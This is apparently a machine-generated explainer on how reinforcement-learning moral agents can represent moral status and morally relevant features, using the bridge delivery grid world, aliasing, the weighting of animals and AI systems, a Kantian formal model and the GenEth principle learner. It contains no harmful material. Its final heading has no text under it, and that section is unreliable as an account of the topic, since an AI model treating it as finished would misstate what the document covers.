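# How learning agents can represent moral status and morally relevant features

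## Moral status, relevant features and the state of a learning agent

Machine ethics is the study of how machines behave toward people and other machines. Researchers in the field try to build artificial moral agents, which are programs or robots that respect moral requirements while doing an ordinary job such as driving a car or carrying a parcel. Much recent work uses reinforcement learning, in which an agent tries out actions, receives a number as reward or penalty after each one, and gradually learns to choose the actions that bring more reward. Such an agent can respond only to what its description of the world contains. If the description leaves out the people nearby, training cannot teach the agent when to make way for them. Its designers therefore have to decide whose interests the description should cover and which facts about them it should include.

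A moral agent can act rightly or wrongly. A moral patient is an entity that others can wrong and whose interests count for its own sake. Most adult humans are both, while a newborn baby is only a patient. Whether a machine can be a moral agent depends on how demanding the definition is. The standard conception, as *Digital me ontology and ethics* (2020) summarises it, requires rationality, free will or autonomy, and phenomenal consciousness. Few people would say a delivery robot has all of these. In 2004, Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders proposed a much weaker test, which counts an entity as a moral agent if its actions can cause moral good or evil. Knoks and Slavkovik (2026), in *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents*, treat this weaker test as a stipulation. They point out that even a rudimentary machine can hurt or help people, which is reason enough to design it with care, whether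 or not anyone could hold it responsible.

An entity with moral status, also called moral standing, is a moral patient. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Grounds of Moral Status* defines such an entity as one that counts morally in its own right, even if only slightly. For example, an animal has moral status if there is some moral reason to avoid its suffering for the animal's own sake, regardless of the effects on anyone else. Philosophers disagree about whether moral status comes in degrees and which properties confer it.

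An entity's condition is a separate matter: where it is, whether it is injured, whether it is in danger. A woman who falls into a river changes her condition and keeps her status. People can confuse the two because both affect how strong the reasons to help are. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns against reading status off the strength of a reason, and gives the case of a human and a rabbit who are both about to die. The philosophers Jeff McMahan and Peter Singer hold, on different grounds, that death is very bad for an ordinary adult human and not very bad for most animals. On their views the reason to save the human is much stronger. That alone is compatible with equal status, since the human may simply have more to lose. (McMahan does think that the statuses differ, but he has other arguments for it.)

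The vocabulary of machine ethics obscures this distinction, because some papers use "status" for something other than whether a being counts morally. In *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*, Dargasz (2025) uses the "statuses" of persons to mean conditions such as their position and how long they can stay afloat. Knoks and Slavkovik use the "moral status" of an agent's behaviour to mean whether the behaviour is good or right.

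### The bridge scenario

*Acting for the Right Reasons* (Baum, Dargasz and colleagues, 2024) describes a small grid world that isolates a few elements of moral decision-making. It has a northern and a southern shore, a narrow bridge between them, and water everywhere else. A robot starts on a random field on the northern shore and has to deliver a package to a random field on the southern shore as fast as possible. At each step it can move one field north, east, south or west, stay idle, or pull a person out of an adjacent water field.

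People wander aimlessly about this world, and occasionally one falls off the bridge. If the robot enters a bridge field where a person is standing, it pushes that person into the nearest water. Anyone in the water drowns after a certain time without help. Dargasz's master's thesis develops the scenario further and specifies that only the robot can save them. In her description, the robot only risks pushing the person in when they collide.

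Besides making its delivery, the robot has two duties. It must not push people off the bridge, so it has to wait until the bridge is clear, and it must rescue anyone who is drowning, even though this makes the package late. The robot can often fulfil both duties, but they conflict when one person is drowning and another is standing on the bridge, blocking the way. If the robot waits, the drowning person may die. If it rushes ahead, it may push the person on the bridge into the water, and they will need rescuing too.

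Baum and colleagues call this a moral dilemma in the weak sense that moral requirements conflict, and they leave open whether one of the two actions is still right. Dargasz observes that intuitions about the case shift with how likely the agent is to push the person off, how severe the harm would be, and how likely the agent is to arrive in time if it waits. If collisions in the simulation only sometimes push people in, the right choice may therefore depend on how often they do.

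Moral status does not vary in this world. Every person counts, and the rules give no one priority over anyone else. If a dog fell off the bridge, the statement "a person is drowning" would still be false, and a robot that relied on that statement would continue its delivery. The designers decided in advance who counts, and left the robot to respond to people's conditions.

### The delivery as a decision process

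Researchers in reinforcement learning usually model a task as a Markov decision process. Dargasz defines it as a tuple

$$(S, A, P, R, \mu, \gamma)$$

with these parts:

- $S$ is the set of possible states. A state is the description of the world on which the agent's choice can depend.
- $A$ is the set of actions.
- $P(s' \mid s, a)$ is the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$. A step from one state to the next is a transition.
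- $R(s, a, s')$ is the reward function, which assigns a number to each transition.
- $\mu$ gives the probability of starting in each state.
- $\gamma$, the discount factor, is a number from 0 to 1 that sets how much later rewards count.

The word "Markov" means that the probabilities $P$ assigns to the next state depend only on the present state and action. The state must therefore include anything from the earlier history that affects what happens next. For example, someone who has been in the water for a long time is closer to drowning than someone who has just fallen in, so the state has to include the time remaining before the person drowns.

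From a step $t$ until the end of the episode at step $T$, the agent collects the discounted return

$$\sum_{k=t+1}^{T} \gamma^{\,k-t-1} r_k ,$$

where $r_k$ is the reward at step $k$. The next reward counts in full, the one after it is multiplied by $\gamma$, the following one by $\gamma^2$, and so on. For the delivery, where the only reward comes on arrival, Dargasz suggests a value near 1, such as 0.99. A reward of 1 that arrives on the fifty-first step is then worth about 0.61 at the start. With a discount factor of 0.9 it would be worth about 0.005, and a learning robot would have very little to steer by.

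A policy maps states to actions, $\pi : S \to A$, although some policies choose actions at random with fixed probabilities. An optimal policy has the highest expected return from every state. In Dargasz's setting, the robot does not know $P$ and has to find a good policy by trial and error.

In the plain delivery task, the state is the robot's position and the reward is 1 for reaching the goal and 0 otherwise, so neither includes moral facts. To add them, Dargasz uses a labelled Markov decision process, which has a set of true-or-false statements $AP$ and a function $L : S \to 2^{AP}$ that gives the statements that are true in each state. The bridge example has two labels, $B$ for a person being on the bridge and $D$ for a person drowning.

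This assumes the agent has access to the state. A robot with a camera may not see someone in the water behind a pillar. A partially observable Markov decision process covers such cases by adding a set of observations and the probability of each one given the last action and the state it led to. The agent must then choose based on what it observes, possibly using memory.

### Supervenience and aliasing

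A principle from moral philosophy sets a minimum for what the state must contain. Two situations cannot differ in what is right unless they also differ in some other fact. Philosophers say that the ethical supervenes on those other facts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supervenience in Ethics* gives the example of a bank manager who wrongfully embezzles a client's money. It seems impossible for a second act to match the embezzlement in every other way, including the sum, the method, the customers' trust and the consequences, and yet be right. Vayrynen (2016) extends the principle to moral goodness and to reasons for action.

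Philosophers dispute how to describe the facts on which moral facts supervene. If supernatural beings are possible, for instance, their dealings might make an ethical difference without making a natural one, so these facts may not all be natural. The dispute hardly affects a robot whose world consists of positions and times. A more serious limitation for designers is that supervenience is only a form of covariation. If two actions differ in rightness, they must also differ in some other way, but supervenience doesn't specify which difference matters or why.

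Let $f(w)$ be the state that the designers' encoding assigns to a situation $w$, and let $X(w)$ be the set of actions that are permissible in $w$. The agent takes the action $\pi(f(w))$. If two situations $w_1$ and $w_2$ receive the same state, the agent does the same thing in both, and if $X(w_1)$ and $X(w_2)$ have no action in common, it acts wrongly in at least one of them. Choosing at random does not solve the problem, because an agent that acts rightly with probability $p$ in $w_1$ can act rightly with probability at most $1-p$ in $w_2$. By supervenience, $w_1$ and $w_2$ differ in some further fact, which the encoding could have captured. The agent can act rightly in every situation only if all the situations that share a state have at least one permissible action in common.

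Aliasing is the failure to meet this kind of requirement. *Lateralization in Agents' Decision Making* (2023) defines it in terms of environmental states that appear identical to the agent but require different actions. The term comes from robotics and reinforcement learning, where it has no moral meaning. The survey *Reinforcement Learning* gives the example of a robot that leaves an office and ends up in one of two places that both look like "hall" but require different actions to get to the printer. A robot that treats the two places as one cannot behave optimally.

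The same thing happens on the northern shore if the state holds only the robot's position. Someone may be drowning a few fields to the east or to the west, with just enough time for a rescue. The robot ought to step towards them, but its state is the same in both cases. Adding the label $D$ would indicate that a rescue is due, but not where. Even $B$ and $D$ together do not distinguish the case in which the robot can fulfil both duties from the dilemma in which it cannot. Baum and colleagues therefore supply the labels along with information about which kinds of action exclude each other in the current state.

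Aliasing also distorts what an agent learns about situations that it describes correctly. *A Theoretical Justification for Asymmetric Actor-Critic Algorithms* (2025) describes a world with two doors, one to a treasure and one to a tiger. The agent can tell the doors apart, but both rooms behind them are dark, and its state is only its last observation. For a policy that always enters, estimating values one step ahead gives the dark state a value of $\frac{1}{2(1-\gamma)}$, which blends the values of the two rooms. Each door then receives $\frac{\gamma}{2(1-\gamma)}$. With a discount factor $\gamma$ of 0.99, the dark state is worth 50 and both doors are worth 49.5, so these estimates give the agent no reason to prefer the door to the treasure.

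*Closed-Loop Learning of Visual Control Policies* (2011) describes two early-1990s remedies for ambiguous states. Whitehead and Ballard's algorithm identifies these states and avoids them, while Chrisman's builds a short-term memory to resolve the ambiguity. Avoidance suits a robot looking for a printer better than one with a duty to rescue, which may have to go where its information is poor. Memory helps only if the agent observed the missing fact, or some sign of it, earlier.

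Merging situations can be useful. *Uncertainty Maximization in Partially Observable Domains* (2021) notes that learning is easier when a representation treats states requiring the same action as equivalent. The robot does not need to represent the colour of a drowning person's coat. Knoks and Slavkovik illustrate moral relevance with a choice between buying a plane ticket and giving the money to Doctors Without Borders. The fact that people are dying for lack of a doctor is morally relevant, while the doctors' average height is not.

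### Reasons and verdicts

A morally relevant feature can change what an agent ought to do, but it rarely decides the matter alone. Knoks and Slavkovik separate *contributory* categories, such as being a reason for or against an action, from *overall* ones, such as being required or permissible, which reflect all the relevant features. In their example, you have promised to meet a friend for dinner and come across a drowning child. The child's danger is a reason to save her, the promise is a reason to go to dinner, and the overall verdict is that you must save the child. The promise is outweighed but still counts, which helps explain why you feel that you should apologise to your friend. Facts that count for or against an action are normative reasons. On the bridge, $B$ counts against crossing and $D$ counts in favour of a rescue, but neither is an overall verdict.

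Other facts matter only indirectly. If someone coerced you into the promise, the coercion may not be a reason to do anything, but it can stop the promise from being a reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Weighing Reasons* calls such facts conditions or modifiers and distinguishes them from the reasons they cancel, strengthen or weaken. A state has to include these facts too, because one that records promises but omits coercion will not distinguish a binding promise from one voided by coercion.

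A policy specifies only which action to take in each state. Suppose an agent must save a child whether or not it has promised someone dinner. It could choose correctly at that moment without any record of the promise. But if it did make the promise, it owes that person an apology once the child is safe, so its state has to keep a record of the promise during the rescue.

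## Deciding which entities count and how much

The designers of the bridge scenario counted only persons. A machine on a real river path will also meet dogs, swans and perhaps other robots, and its designers need to decide which of them it can wrong. *Moral Circle Explosion* (Sebo, 2022) lists eight theories of what gives an entity moral standing. The grounds that matter most for a robot among people and animals are sentience, rational agency, species membership and social relations.

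### Grounds of moral status

Sentience is the capacity for conscious experiences that feel good or bad. Butlin and Lappas (2025) argue in *Principles for Responsible AI Consciousness Research* that sentience is enough to make something a moral patient, because suffering is contrary to the interests of any being that can experience it, and we owe it to such beings to reduce their suffering where we can. According to *Moral Status*, cars and paintings have no interests, so nothing can go well or badly for them and nobody can wrong them.

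The hardest objection concerns humans and animals with similar minds. If sentience grounds full moral status, most animals have the same status as most people. Defenders reply that the people usually have more to lose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that this reply doesn't help with a human with a severe and permanent cognitive impairment, who may have about as much at stake as a dog. Most people think this human still has a higher status than the dog, but some defenders of animals reject that opinion.

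No sensor detects feeling, so a robot would have to rely on indirect signs, which are disputable. Hermit crabs, for example, will tolerate a stronger electric shock to keep a better shell. The philosopher Jonathan Birch takes such trade-offs as evidence that a crab represents the value of what it could lose. In *Sacrificing Humans for Insects and AI*, a review of books by Birch, Sebo and the anthropologist Webb Keane, Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong (2025) reply that a chess program also weighs the loss of a bishop against control of the board, presumably without feeling anything.

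Kant based moral status on rational agency, the capacity to set one's own ends by reasoning about what to do. This explains how an act can wrong someone without hurting them. A false promise wrongs its victim even if she never finds out because, as *Kantian Deontology Meets AI Alignment* (2023) explains, it forces her into a situation she has not consented to. But newborn babies cannot reason in this way, and some people never will. Counting the *potential* to reason would include the babies, but potential is a doubtful basis for rights, since a potential president has no right to command the army. It would also leave out people whose impairment is permanent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Cognitive Disability and Moral Status* describes proposals to grant them full status by "courtesy" or by "proxy", which seem ad hoc. A robot would also have trouble applying Kant's criterion,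 because someone who is unconscious in the water gives no sign of being able to reason.

Species membership avoids these exclusions, because every human baby is human. It also fits the common opinion that all conscious humans have full status and most animals do not. Because the criterion is simple and hard to misread, it protects vulnerable people from others who would set the bar for mental capacity too high. Its weakness is that ancestry and DNA seem morally irrelevant in themselves. If there were a species of intelligent Martians, a severely impaired human would have full status under this criterion, but a Martian with the same abilities would not. Counting members of any intelligent species would fix this, but impaired individuals would still inherit their status from abilities that only other members have.

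Relational accounts base moral status on ties such as being someone's child or belonging to a community. Parents owe more to their own child than to a stranger's, and these accounts extend that idea to moral status itself. But moral status is supposed to give every agent a reason to consider whoever has it. If a child counted only because of her ties to other humans, a visiting Martian would have no reason to spare her. Relations therefore seem to explain special duties better than they explain who counts at all.

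A robot that assigned moral status based on relations would need a record of who belongs to whom and what they have done together. Designers using any of the other three grounds would in practice build the same detector, which would recognise kinds of body such as "human" and "dog". Their choice of ground would affect a separate table that assigns a status to each kind, and they could correct this table without retraining the detector.

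### Lists, classes and weights

The simplest table is a yes-or-no list of moral patients, which is easy to inspect but needs a cut-off. According to *Arbitrariness and the threshold for moral status*, most properties that philosophers cite, including sentience, come in degrees, so a theory has to justify how much of the property is enough. A list also doesn't help an agent choose between two patients who need help at the same time.

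Ordered classes also rank entities. If persons rank above dogs, a robot considers dogs only when its options are equally good for persons. Designers can write this kind of priority into default rules about persons and animals. Numerical weights instead allow trade-offs between classes. A designer who is unsure whether an entity is a moral patient can multiply its weight by the probability that it is.

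Suppose a person has weight 1 and a dog has weight 0.3, and that the probability of a dog being a patient is 0.95. These numbers are invented. Each dog then counts for

$$0.3 \times 0.95 = 0.285 .$$

The robot can rescue one drowning person or a group of drowning dogs, but not both. If it simply adds up what it can save, the options compare as follows.

| Form of the answer | One person or three dogs | One person or four dogs |
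|---|---|---|
| List with persons only | person | person |
| List with persons and dogs, one point each | dogs (3 to 1) | dogs (4 to 1) |
| Ordered classes | person | person |
| Weights | person (1 to 0.9) | dogs (1.2 to 1) |
| Weights times probability | person (1 to 0.855) | dogs (1.14 to 1) |

The probability doesn't change the result in these two cases, but it would with three people and ten dogs. With plain weights, both groups total 3, while adjusting for the probability lowers the dogs' total to 2.85.

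The case for saving the four dogs is that each would otherwise lose its life, and the loss to one is no smaller because others are drowning beside it. If weights add up, someone who would let any number of dogs die to save one person cannot give a dog any fixed positive weight, however small. Kant's claim that persons have a value "exalted above all price" supports saving the person instead. A thing with a price can be replaced by an equivalent, and a robot that lets a person die to save four dogs in effect treats the dogs as the person's equivalent. Many people would also be appalled if the robot saved the dogs, even if the dogs' combined weight were greater.

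A small change in the weight can also reverse the result. With a weight of 0.25, the four dogs come to 0.95 and the person counts for more. Nobody can measure a dog's moral weight that precisely. Literary Hub's *Will Humanity Ever Fully Include the Nonhuman World in Its Moral Circle*, an excerpt from Sebo's book *The Moral Circle*, warns that even lifespan and number of neurons are at best imperfect proxies for how much welfare an animal can have. For instance, brains that run faster may fit more experience into an hour.

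Designers also have to decide what the 0.3 measures. Peter Singer holds that equal interests deserve equal consideration, so a person can take priority over a dog only because the dog has less to lose. Shelly Kagan holds that the interests of less sophisticated beings also count for less in themselves, which Sebo describes as a kind of double counting. Suppose a dog loses 0.3 times as much as a person by dying. On Singer's view, its death counts 0.3 times as much as a person's. If its interests also have a weight of 0.3, as they might for Kagan, its death counts 0.09 times as much, and it takes twelve dogs to outweigh one person. A designer who records the size of the loss in the robot's state and then applies a weight that already includes it has accidentally adopted something like Kagan's view.

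Ordered classes have their own problems when the stakes or risks are unequal. If the robot applied them strictly, it would save a person's umbrella before a drowning dog. Even if the ranking covered only threats to life, any detour to rescue a dog might raise the danger to people nearby by one in a million. A strict ranking puts avoiding even that risk ahead of preventing the dog's certain death, so the robot would hardly ever help an animal. The ranking needs a threshold below which risks to people do not count, and the threshold brings back some of the arbitrariness of using numbers.

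Adding up weights misses the difference between harming and failing to help. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes full moral status as involving a very strong presumption against interfering with someone and a weaker reason to aid them. Suppose a robot gives a person a weight of 1 and four drowning dogs a combined weight of 1.14. This might justify saving the dogs instead of helping the person, but it doesn't follow that the robot may push a person off a bridge to reach the dogs, even though the weights are the same. For the same reason, nobody may kill one person to save two. Lesser status may also mean having fewer protections, such as a claim against being hurt but none against being killed. An agent can represent these differences in a table with separate entries for harm, rescue and fair treatment, but not with a single number for each kind of entity.

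### The case for precaution

Sebo describes two ways of handling uncertainty about whether a being is sentient. An expected-value principle multiplies what is at stake by the probability of sentience, as in the example above. A precautionary principle treats the being as fully sentient whenever there is doubt. For the dog, with a 0.95 probability of sentience, the choice between them only changes the figure from 0.285 to 0.3. The choice matters more for insects, whose sentience is much less certain.

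Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong imagine a runaway trolley that will destroy either a colony of ten million ants or your neighbour. Elsewhere they suppose, for illustration, that an insect has a 10 per cent chance of having one millionth of a human's sentience. On those figures, the colony's expected weight is one person. Its weight is ten people under the precautionary principle, which does not discount for the probability. The world has about $10^{19}$ insects, so either principle puts their combined interests far above those of humanity.

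In *The Edge of Sentience*, Birch argues for precaution because people who deny sentience where it exists tend to do terrible harm, whereas unnecessary precautions often do less damage, and damage that is easier to control. He gives the example of Kate Bainbridge, whose doctors wrongly assumed that she was not conscious and kept her intubated for months without sedation. He calls for precautions in proportion to the risk for any "sentience candidate", a system for which the evidence shows a realistic possibility of sentience and is rich enough to help people design safeguards. Sentience candidates include octopuses, many crabs and all adult insects.

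Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong reply that caution alone doesn't favor either side, since one can be cautious about hurting fish or about taking away a fisherman's livelihood. Whether wrongly denying sentience does more harm overall than wrongly attributing it depends on how common and how severe each error is, which science has yet to settle. They add that what Birch's proposal requires in practice depends almost entirely on the meaning of "proportionate", which he leaves to committees.

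For the robot, the strength of Birch's argument varies with the task. Steering round an ants' nest takes only a few seconds, so a small chance that ants can suffer is reason enough to do it. In a rescue, wrongly treating something as sentient can also do harm, because the robot may leave a person in the water to save something that feels nothing. Sebo acknowledges this risk of putting objects before subjects, but he thinks the opposite error is worse. He proposes considering every being with a non-negligible chance of mattering and giving priority to those more likely to matter. That would let a robot ignore bacteria, provided someone had decided which chances are negligible.

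### Artificial systems as patients

The thing in the water might also be another delivery robot. A rule that grants moral status only to humans excludes it at once, but the other grounds of status do not. Butlin and Lappas report that in 2023 a large team drew up fourteen indicators of consciousness from neuroscientific theories. The team found no AI system with more than a few of them, but judged that engineers could probably build most of the indicators with existing techniques.

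This approach assumes that performing the right computations is enough for consciousness. Anil Seth argues instead that only living things can be conscious, while Peter Godfrey-Smith points to patterns of electrical activity that depend on brain chemistry. In 2023, David Chalmers put the chance of conscious successors to language models within a decade at 25 per cent or more, but warned against taking the exact number too seriously. Butlin and Lappas see little reason to think that any existing system is conscious, but want organisations to prepare for the possibility.

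Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026), in *Artificial Persons*, argue that the debate has focused too much on sentience. They start from John Rawls's political conception of the person, on which anyone with a sense of justice and a conception of the good is a full and equal member of society. They argue that neither capacity requires feeling, so a non-sentient AI system could in principle be a person. They do not think that any current system qualifies or that the capacities will appear unless someone deliberately builds them. If someone does, Howells-Whitaker and Lazar would accept the resulting systems as persons and rethink what natural and artificial persons owe one another, because the two would differ in how they persist and why they cooperate. On this view, a being that cannot suffer could have stronger claims than an animal that can, and a reader who finds that absurd has a reason to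 doubt Rawls's conception as a general account of who counts.

Pasandi and Pasandi (2026), in *Alignment Is Not Enough*, think that nobody can verify a machine's inner states, and they propose basing graduated moral consideration on the relations people form with AI systems. Their evidence shows that these relations matter to people. Users of the companion app Replika, for instance, suffered when the company changed its characters' personalities. That is a reason to protect the users, but it doesn't establish that anyone wronged the characters. The inability to verify inner states is also less decisive than they suggest, because a designer who works with probabilities can use evidence that falls short of proof.

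Numerical weights are especially hard to apply to artificial systems because they require a count of moral patients. Butlin and Lappas ask what it would mean morally to run several copies of a system, and even how to count the systems at risk. If each copy had its own weight, a company could make its systems outweigh the people on the bridge by starting more copies. For now the case of the second robot is easy, because none of these authors thinks that current systems are known to be conscious or to be persons. The designers can put the human first and keep a revisable entry for artificial systems.

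### A formal model of treating people as means

Kant's rule that one must never treat a person merely as a means, but always also as an end, needs a record of who the persons are and how an action affects them. Lindner and Bentzen (2018), in *A Formalization of Kant's Second Formulation of the Categorical Imperative*, make that record explicit. Their model is a tuple

$$(A, B, C, F, G, P, K, W).$$

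- $A$, $B$ and $C$ are sets of true-or-false variables for actions, background facts and consequences.
- $F$ contains an equation for each consequence, which fixes its truth value from the other variables.
- $G$ lists the goals of each action.
- $P$ is the set of moral patients, including the agent.
- $K \subseteq (A \cup C) \times P \times \{+,-\}$ states which actions and consequences affect which patients, and whether for better or worse.
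- $W$ contains the situations, each of which fixes one action and the background facts.

One event causes another in this model if both happen and the second would not have happened without the first. An action treats a patient as an end if at least one of its goals affects the patient positively and none affects the patient negatively. Lindner and Bentzen offer two readings of "means". On Reading 1, an action treats someone as a means if it brings about something that affects them and that in turn causes one of the agent's goals. On Reading 2 it is enough that a direct consequence of the action affects them, whether or not it serves the goal. With either reading, an action is permissible if and only if

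$$\forall p \in P:\ \mathrm{Means}(p) \rightarrow \mathrm{End}(p).$$

The two readings give different verdicts in the bridge example. The robot's only goal is to deliver the parcel. Crossing the bridge causes the delivery and, if someone is standing there, also causes a push that affects that person negatively. The parcel would arrive even if the person stayed on the bridge, so the push does not cause the delivery. On Reading 1, the robot therefore doesn't use the person as a means and may cross. On Reading 2, the push makes the person a means, and because none of the robot's goals benefits them, crossing is forbidden. The robot's duty not to push people therefore requires Reading 2. Lindner and Bentzen find the same difference in the trolley problem, where Reading 1 permits diverting a tram from five people towards one and Reading 2 forbids it.

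The model forbids some actions that a count of benefits would allow. For example, Bob gives Alice flowers only so that Celia will be happy when she sees Alice's delight. Everyone gains, but the model forbids the gift because Bob uses Alice's happiness without having it as a goal. In other cases the rule is too lenient on its own. If Alice is drowning and Bob walks on, both readings of the rule permit this because he isn't using her for anything. Lindner and Bentzen therefore add a principle that requires the agent to choose, among permissible actions, one whose goals benefit the most patients.

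The model's verdicts depend on which entities belong to $P$. If the creature on the bridge is not in the set, the condition does not apply to it, and the robot may push it into the water on either reading. Lindner and Bentzen include only persons in the set. If a designer added dogs, two drowning dogs would take precedence over one drowning person, because the additional principle considers only the number of individuals. The model does not represent degrees of status. It also does not represent degrees of harm, so a bruise and a death both appear as a minus sign.

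A human also has to specify the relation $K$, which is equally important. *Formalizing Kantian Ethics* (2026) criticises the model for basing moral evaluation on an informal and subjective notion of affect. Lindner and Bentzen have implemented their rule in a Python library called HERA, which checks whether an action is permissible. It reads the effects, goals and patients from a file, with the patients already chosen by somebody else.

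### Who should decide

At present, a designer usually decides which entities count and how much. Lindner and Bentzen leave even the choice between their two readings to the person who builds the model. Designers know what the robot's sensors can distinguish, but that doesn't give them the authority to decide whether the robot may let a stranger's dog drown. A system can also acquire moral weights that nobody chose, as when a language model's decisions imply a ranking of lives.

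Ethicists can find problems in a table of which entities count and how much, such as hidden double counting or the exclusion of babies, but they don't agree on what the table should contain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's survey suggests that no existing account fully explains the common view of the moral status of humans and animals, so companies that hire different philosophers may get different tables.

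Birch would have citizens' panels of 150 to 450 people decide which precautions are proportionate. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong doubt that so many people could all take part in a discussion or master the science, and they note that whoever sets the agenda has much of the power. They also expect human panels to protect human interests. But if each species instead had seats in proportion to its population, its degree of sentience and the probability that it is sentient, insects would have about a hundred representatives for every one that humans had.

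Public opinion also depends on how an AI is described. *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (Pauketat, Shank and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments in which 2,702 participants read descriptions of an AI as autonomous, sentient, both or neither. Describing it as sentient increased moral consideration for AI more than describing it as autonomous did. A panel's verdict on a robot could therefore depend on whether its briefing papers call the robot sentient. Even so, a public body has the best claim to set minimum protections for everyone the robot may meet, provided that it publishes its reasons and experts with opposing views write the briefing.

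Users have a more limited claim to set the weights. An owner may reasonably ask the robot to look after her own dog first when two dogs are in trouble, as she would herself. She has no right to lower the weight the robot gives to the people on the bridge, who never agreed to her settings and will bear the consequences.

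## Choosing the features on which a verdict depends

Once designers have settled whose interests count, they have to choose which facts should affect what the robot does. Researchers have approached this by collecting judgements about particular cases and looking for the features that would explain them, because designers who just list whatever seems important, such as danger, promises and consent, have no way of noticing an omission. Some researchers consult a few ethicists, and others analyse the choices of millions of people online.

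### Learning a principle from ethicists' verdicts

Anderson and Anderson (2014), in *GenEth*, present a program that builds a list of features in a dialogue with an ethicist. It relies on the idea of a prima facie duty, which binds an agent unless another duty overrides it. As Anderson and Anderson explain in *Toward ethical intelligent autonomous healthcare agents*, defenders of this idea think it is intuitively obvious in particular cases which duty should prevail, but they have not supplied a principle for deciding. GenEth tries to infer one from cases on which ethicists agree. It represents them as follows:

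- A feature, such as harm or respect for autonomy, has an integer degree for each action. A positive number means that the feature is present and a negative number that it is absent.
- For each feature there is a duty either to increase it or to reduce it. If the duty is to reduce the feature, the sign flips, so an action that does one degree of harm scores −1 on the duty to minimise harm.
- An action is a list of its scores on all the duties.
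- A case compares two actions. Subtracting the scores of the worse action from those of the better one gives a positive case. Subtracting the other way round gives a negative case, which is a comparison that the principle must reject.

For example, a patient refuses her medication, and a care robot can either notify a supervisor or keep quiet. Notifying scores 1 on the duty to minimise harm and −1 on the duty to respect autonomy, written (1, −1), while keeping quiet scores (−1, 1). If the ethicists favour notifying, the positive case is the first pair of scores minus the second, (2, −2).

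A principle states when action $a_1$ is preferable to action $a_2$:

$$p(a_1,a_2) \leftarrow \bigvee_{j=1}^{m}\ \bigwedge_{i=1}^{n}\ \left(\Delta d_i \ge v_{i,j}\right)$$

Here $\Delta d_i$ is the score of $a_1$ on duty $i$ minus the score of $a_2$, and $v_{i,j}$ is a lower bound on that difference. The bounds are grouped into sets called clauses, and $a_1$ is preferable if the differences meet every bound in at least one clause.

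GenEth finds the bounds using inductive logic programming, a form of machine learning that infers logical rules from positive and negative examples. It starts with bounds so low that every comparison passes, then raises them until no negative example passes. If a positive example then fails, the program adds another clause to cover it.

### Two driving cases

One of Anderson and Anderson's examples is a car that can take control from its driver. In Case 1, there is an object ahead and the driver moves into a clear lane. In Case 2, the driver has been going in and out of the lane with nothing ahead. The ethicist names three features, all of which the car should increase: preventing collisions, staying in lane and respecting the driver's autonomy. The scores below are in that order.

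| | Take control | Leave the driver alone | Better action | Positive case | Negative case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1 | (1, −1, −1) | (1, −1, 1) | leave alone | (0, 0, 2) | (0, 0, −2) |
| Case 2 | (1, 1, −1) | (1, −1, 1) | take control | (0, 2, −2) | (0, −2, 2) |

The program learns from these cases in five steps:

1. The scores run from −1 to 1, so the differences can run from −2 to 2. GenEth starts with the bounds (−2, −2, −2), which both versions of Case 1 satisfy.
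2. It raises the bound on autonomy to −1. The negative case now fails, because −2 is below −1, and the positive case still passes. After Case 1, the principle is (−2, −2, −1).
3. Case 2 shows that this principle is wrong. Its positive case has −2 for autonomy and fails, while its negative case passes.
4. GenEth starts again from (−2, −2, −2). A bound of −1 on autonomy excludes the negative version of Case 1, and a bound of −1 on staying in lane excludes that of Case 2. The resulting clause, (−2, −1, −1), accepts the positive version of Case 1 but still rejects that of Case 2.
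5. Case 2 therefore needs its own clause. The bound on autonomy has to stay at −2 for the positive case to pass. The two negative cases have lane differences of 0 and −2, so a lane bound of 1 excludes both. The second clause is (−2, 1, −2).

The learned principle is

$$(\Delta\text{lane} \ge -1 \ \wedge\ \Delta\text{autonomy} \ge -1)\ \vee\ \Delta\text{lane} \ge 1 .$$

An action is preferable if it is at most one degree worse on each duty, or if it is at least one degree better at staying in lane. The bound on collisions never changed, because in each case both actions prevented collisions equally well.

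Adding four cases and two features (keeping to the speed limit and preventing imminent harm to persons) expands the principle to five clauses. Under one clause, an action is still preferable if it is at least one degree better at staying in lane, whatever else it does. Under another, an action is preferable if it is at least one degree better at preventing harm.

These two clauses can conflict. If a driver is about to hit a pedestrian and does not react, the car could take control and swerve into an empty lane. Swerving satisfies the harm clause and staying in lane satisfies the lane clause, so the principle in effect ranks the two as equal. None of the six training cases involved a choice between staying in lane and saving a life. In the Andersons' own test, a majority of five ethicists agreed with GenEth on every question, but none of the driving questions involved this choice either. The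 features are adequate here, so the remedy is to add this choice as a seventh training case, which would force the program to include a condition on harm in the lane clause.

### Contradictions between verdicts

Other failures show that a feature is missing. In Case 3, a driver is speeding to take a passenger to hospital, and the ethicist would leave him alone. In Case 5, a driver is greatly exceeding the speed limit for no apparent reason, and the ethicist would take control. Suppose the only features were autonomy and keeping to the speed limit, each scored from −1 to 1. Subtracting the rejected action's scores from the preferred action's would give (2, −2) for Case 3 and (−2, 2) for Case 5. Each is the negative of the other, so the two verdicts would require the same comparison to be both accepted and rejected, which no set of bounds can do.

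If both verdicts are right, this is aliasing, and the description omits a difference that matters. One remedy is to add a feature. If a third number scores the prevention of imminent harm, Case 3 becomes (2, −2, 2) and Case 5 becomes (−2, 2, 0). The other is to use a finer scale. If speeding greatly scores −2 instead of −1, and stopping it scores 2, Case 5 becomes (−2, 4) and no longer matches. Anderson and Anderson's own scores use both remedies. Either would remove the contradiction, but they have different implications for someone who greatly exceeds the limit on the way to hospital. The ethicist also has to judge that case to find out which difference matters.

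One of the verdicts may also be wrong, and an ethicist who adds a feature to explain it will build the mistake into the principle. GenEth also finds contradictions only among the cases that somebody has entered.

Subtraction can also create contradictions. An increase from no harm to slight harm and an increase from severe to very severe harm both give a difference of 1. If ethicists think only one of these increases justifies overriding a patient's wishes, they have to space the degrees differently, but they can't work out the right spacing from the scale itself.

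### Whose harm a number records

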